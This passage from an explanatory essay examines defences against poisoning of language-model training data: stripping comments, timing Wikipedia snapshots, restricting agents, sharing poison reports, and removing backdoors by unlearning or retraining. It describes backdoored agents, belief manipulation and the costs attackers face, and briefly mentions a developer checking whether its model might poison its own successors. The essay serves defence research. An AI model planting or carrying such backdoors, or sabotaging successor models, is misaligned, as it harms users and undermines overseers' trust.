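A cap of 100 documents per site would force an attacker to use at least three sites to place 250 documents. It would also exclude nearly all of Wikipedia, so the developer would have to exempt large trusted sources, the ones attackers would most like to use. An attacker can also avoid the cap with comment spam, by leaving one comment on each of thousands of sites.

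### Limiting what a stranger's text can reach

Removing comments before training works much as disabling AutoRun did, since the developer doesn't have to recognise the attack. The attacker can't get a comment past this defence by rewriting it, because the developer removes all comments.

Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to data pipelines:

- Extraction software could remove comments, or send them through separate filters for quality or age.
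- Filters could flag pages where anyone can post without logging in, or give them less weight.
- Developers could compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added user content as riskier.

The last idea also gives moderators time to work. If a comment appears in one crawl but not the next, a site owner may have deleted it, and the developer could drop it from the earlier copy too.

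Graf and colleagues did not test these changes, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of comment stripping. If software recognised 95% of comment sections, an attacker would need 20 times as many attempts, which would raise the estimated cost of placing 250 comments from $63 to about $1,260, still a cheap attack. Better-written comments would lower a content filter's recall but not this 95% recognition rate. Attackers could still lower it by seeking out sites with unusual comment software, or by switching to product reviews and guest articles.

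Stripping is also impractical for forums and question-and-answer sites, which consist almost entirely of strangers' posts. On these sites, developers could rely on signs of moderation, such as votes or account age, but attackers can manipulate those signs, as spammers manipulated votes at Yahoo.

Defenders could also intervene through website software. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found. They set up their own copies of WordPress to allow anonymous comments, and all three of their automated methods posted successfully. If WordPress required commenters to log in by default, that one change could protect a large share of these pages, much as the AutoRun update protected computers once Microsoft installed it automatically. Site owners might resist, because some readers won't create an account just to leave a comment.

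Delay protects sources that volunteers already correct, and could blunt Carlini and colleagues' timed edits to Wikipedia. On the English edition, volunteers took about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If the software copied articles in random order over 24 hours, an edit that lasted 2.5 hours would have only about a 10% chance of being there at the right moment:

2.5 / 24 ≈ 0.10

An attacker could improve those odds by using other accounts to restore the edit. Delaying the snapshot's release would work better. Volunteers undo about half of vandalism within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so waiting a day and applying their corrections before release would leave about a fifth of the vandalism that remains after five minutes. The NSA guidance recommends both random order and a review period. Neither helps much against a subtle edit that volunteers would accept, and some smaller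 editions may have too few volunteers to catch even obvious vandalism.

Developers could also keep strangers' text out of the stages where it might do the most damage, by admitting it early in pretraining and using only vetted text for fine-tuning. Clean fine-tuning worked fairly well against the praise for Citroën but not against Hu and colleagues' backdoor, so protecting the later stages doesn't stop every kind of poison. Developers also have to vet the outside datasets and saved models that Minnich and colleagues warn about.

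The closest counterpart to sandboxing is to restrict what the finished model can do. NIST recommends treating models as untrusted parts of a system and designing applications to limit the damage from outputs an attacker controls. An agent with Hu and colleagues' backdoor can't download the attacker's program if it works on an isolated computer that can reach only a few approved addresses, even when nobody knows about the backdoor.

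Restricting an agent's internet access and its permission to change files may be the most durable protection against poisoned agents, because it doesn't depend on finding the poison. But it makes agents less useful, since many tasks require one or the other, and it doesn't prevent belief manipulation, where the harm comes from text the model is supposed to produce.

### Shared reports of poison

Developers of language models have no well-known exchange for reports of poisoned pages. The nearest thing is ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the non-profit MITRE. PromptRiskDB's *Web-Scale Data Poisoning* reproduces the ATLAS record of the lapsed-domain attack, which ATLAS classes as an exercise by researchers. The defences recommended in a related entry, which PromptRiskDB also reproduces, include recording where data came from and removing poisoned items. This advice helps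 a developer plan, but unlike a blacklist, it doesn't give specific addresses to block.

Sharing reports of attacks could work better for training data than it does for malware. Criminals can repack a reported program so that it no longer matches the report, but they can't change a page already saved in an old crawl. A developer that finds a planted page could report the crawl's date, the page's address and a hash of the text, and every other user of that archive could then delete the same copy. This wouldn't stop attackers from planting new pages.

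An exchange would depend on companies reporting the poison they find, and a company might keep quiet to protect its reputation or to avoid revealing its data sources. Someone could also falsely report a competitor's legitimate pages, much as attackers in 2013 tricked Microsoft's automated system into blocking a printer installer. Members would need to see the evidence for each report and be able to reverse a deletion before the next training run.

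Poison Fountain would be a good first test because developers could compare samples of its faulty code without admitting that anyone had harmed their models.

### Repairing a poisoned model

The quickest fix for a language model with a backdoor is to block the trigger. Once a developer knows the phrase that activates the backdoor, software can look for it in incoming requests and remove it or refuse to answer. NIST lists this among the proposed approaches. The filter has to catch variations, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, and the developer can't add the filter to copies of the model that other people have downloaded.

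Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the lack of a rollback mechanism among the weaknesses of deployed systems and consider incident response an open problem. Rollback works well if the poison arrived in the latest batch of fine-tuning data, but if it came from an old crawl, the previous model may have trained on the same poisoned page.

Retraining from scratch is slow and expensive, and it fails if the developer misses too much of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the remaining examples put the backdoor into the new model as well. In one set of experiments with 1% of the data manipulated, retraining failed even after researchers had removed 80% of the poisoned examples. The same could easily happen to a language model. If 2,000 poisoned documents got in and the developer found 80% of them, 400 would remain,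 which is more than the 250 that worked for Souly and colleagues.

Researchers have tried "unlearning", which adjusts an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several practical methods and found that they failed to remove the effects of poisoning. They concluded that the methods show some promise but currently offer little benefit over retraining. Schoepf and Foster are more optimistic. Their method needs only some of the poisoned examples to be identified, and it reduced accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

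Removing a backdoor is much easier if the developer knows its trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) gave language models from three families up to eight backdoors, each triggered by three rare words. One backdoor switched the output to French and another to German. Others changed its mood, put it in capitals or lower case, or made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". To remove a backdoor, the researchers inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary texts, left the rest of each text unchanged and trained the model to continue normally.

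This took only 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens:

20 steps × 1,024 sequences × 4,096 tokens ≈ 84 million

Reflection's Beam trained on about 280,000 times as many, so a repair of this size would cost almost nothing compared with retraining.

Removing one backdoor sometimes removed others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training against the German trigger also suppressed the French one, and so did training against the triggers for capitals and lower case. The same amount of training on clean text had no effect on any backdoor. Bouger and colleagues see this as support for planting a backdoor to remove an attacker's, an idea also proposed in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*.

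The two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the method that removed other kinds. This is discouraging because a backdoor that makes an agent run one particular command also has a fixed output. But Microsoft's scanner is best at finding triggers for fixed outputs, and a developer who has the trigger can train against it directly. The two methods could therefore complement each other, though nobody seems to have tested them together on a model poisoned through web text.

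Belief manipulation has no trigger to train against. A developer can fine-tune the model on balanced comparisons of cars to counter a preference for Citroën, but only after noticing the preference.

### What agencies recommend and developers disclose

Government agencies acknowledge how little anyone can promise. NIST says that detecting poison in a large training corpus "may be very difficult". In their joint guidance, the NSA and its partner agencies call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods. They want publishers and model developers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. That would discourage carelessness, but because the certificate covers only known material, a developer who has never looked for poison could truthfully sign it.

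Some of the agencies' advice looks weaker in light of later experiments. The agencies recommend adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but five months later Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents still worked when the corpus was more than 20 times as large. The agencies also say that a sudden change in a model's behaviour is more likely to be an attack than a gradual one. That may often be true, but a patient attacker can exploit the assumption, as in the experiment where small weekly increases trained a network monitor to accept a flood of traffic.

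*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from the US research programme on backdoors, also recommends vetting data sources, tracking provenance continuously and, probably, monitoring models' outputs. None of these documents is binding on developers.

Developers disclose little about their own defences. Anthropic gave one of the clearer accounts in its 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The company runs a limited set of automatic filters over much, but not all, of its training data, and staff regularly check samples by hand. It expects to catch most attempts to insert extremely harmful material into fine-tuning data, and attempts to insert large amounts of suspicious data at any stage. It does not consider these measures enough to rule out poisoning.

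Anthropic was assessing whether Claude might poison its own successors, but the same filters would apply to text from outsiders. A few hundred ordinary-looking documents are neither extremely harmful nor a large amount, so the company would not expect to catch them. In the same report, Anthropic discussed the risk of adversaries planting backdoors to influence governments that use its models. It had seen no successful example and thought success unlikely, but could not fully rule it out.

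Disclosure may be shrinking. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic stopped publishing certain details about contaminated training data, and that documents from OpenAI and Google have similar limitations. This is only indirect evidence about poisoning, because "contaminated" often refers to test questions that have leaked into the training data. Secrecy about filters helps security because attackers can't practise against them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the filters work.

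### The price of caution

Defences that favour established sources remove some of what makes web text valuable. A blogger who grows roses may describe her local soil better than any encyclopedia, but these defences could exclude her site because few others link to it, she has no licence to sell, and anyone can comment. Stripping comments from pages can also remove a reader's correction while leaving the article's mistake in the training data.

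Small languages would lose more than English from a filter that excludes strangers' text. An English corpus can do without millions of forum posts, but in a language with a million documents online, the filter might remove much of the everyday writing. Developers would then depend more on Wikipedia, which already makes up a larger part of many multilingual datasets. Carlini and colleagues estimated that most of the other-language editions they studied were easier to poison than the English one, so the filter could make the remaining text a better target.

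Caution also favours large companies. The NSA guidance advises organisations that can't vet web-crawled data not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. A university or start-up that followed this advice would have to rely on someone else's corpus or model. A large company can pay for licences, keep its own history of each website and employ people to investigate suspicious pages. Google, for example, has been scoring websites for its search engine since 1998.

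Email became concentrated in a similar way, but training data has an advantage because so many developers start from the same archive, Common Crawl. If it marked comment sections and changes of domain ownership, small developers could use that information without collecting it themselves.
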